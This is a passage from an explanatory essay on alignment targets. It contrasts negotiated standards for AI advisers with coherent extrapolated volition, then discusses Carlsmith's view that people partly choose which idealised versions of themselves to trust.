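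These protections depend on the quality of the negotiation. People whose views have been manipulated may agree to bad standards, and somebody has to decide who has a stake in the system. The selfish majority that worried Yudkowsky could do harm here too. But the negotiators need to agree on much less than they would under CEV. Armstrong's comparison of ideologies gives some reason for hope, since a Marxist and a libertarian who want opposite worlds can both accept that an adviser shouldn't lie about salaries.

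Some idealisation still remains. Tan and colleagues propose holding general-purpose assistants to the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant would tell Fred that his diamond is in box B, which already takes account of what he would want if he knew more. It would also have to judge how hard to press the job chooser about her cyclic preferences, and people who agree on the role may still disagree about that.

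### Choosing which advice to trust

Carlsmith keeps the idealised selves but gives them less authority. He treats them as advisers and thinks people must partly decide for themselves which to trust.

One of his arguments starts from the rule that a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Suppose she already has full information and asks what to do. Under the rule, she should do whatever she would do in the situation she is already in. That doesn't help her, because she hasn't decided yet, so she has to choose without the rule.

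A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every promising way of idealising him led to it. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

Carlsmith thinks some advisers deserve more trust than others. He imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but can understand only what he could. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its own mind and building a civilisation. He still wishes the ghosts well, but he trusts their values less as they become harder to understand.

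The job chooser could consult one version of herself who had spent 20 years in job A and another who had spent 20 years in job C. If they disagreed, she could side with the first because she wanted to become someone who cared about her work. She might then value a point of interest at 420 dollars a year, and this figure would be partly her decision rather than a discovery. Or she could listen to both and keep her cycle. Coherence would matter in her idealised values to the extent that she chose to make it matter.

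If no adviser is the right one, choosing between them may seem as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Carlsmith replies that someone picking between two identical things is indifferent, whereas someone deciding what sort of person to be is not. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain what makes one such decision better than another, and he admits that he hasn't worked out a full account.

His view offers no argument that would move Caligula, who could choose advisers as cruel as himself. It is more useful against manipulation, at least before it happens. The altruist can refuse to read the novel that would turn him into an egoist, but if somebody tricks him into reading it, he is then just as free to trust the egoist he has become.
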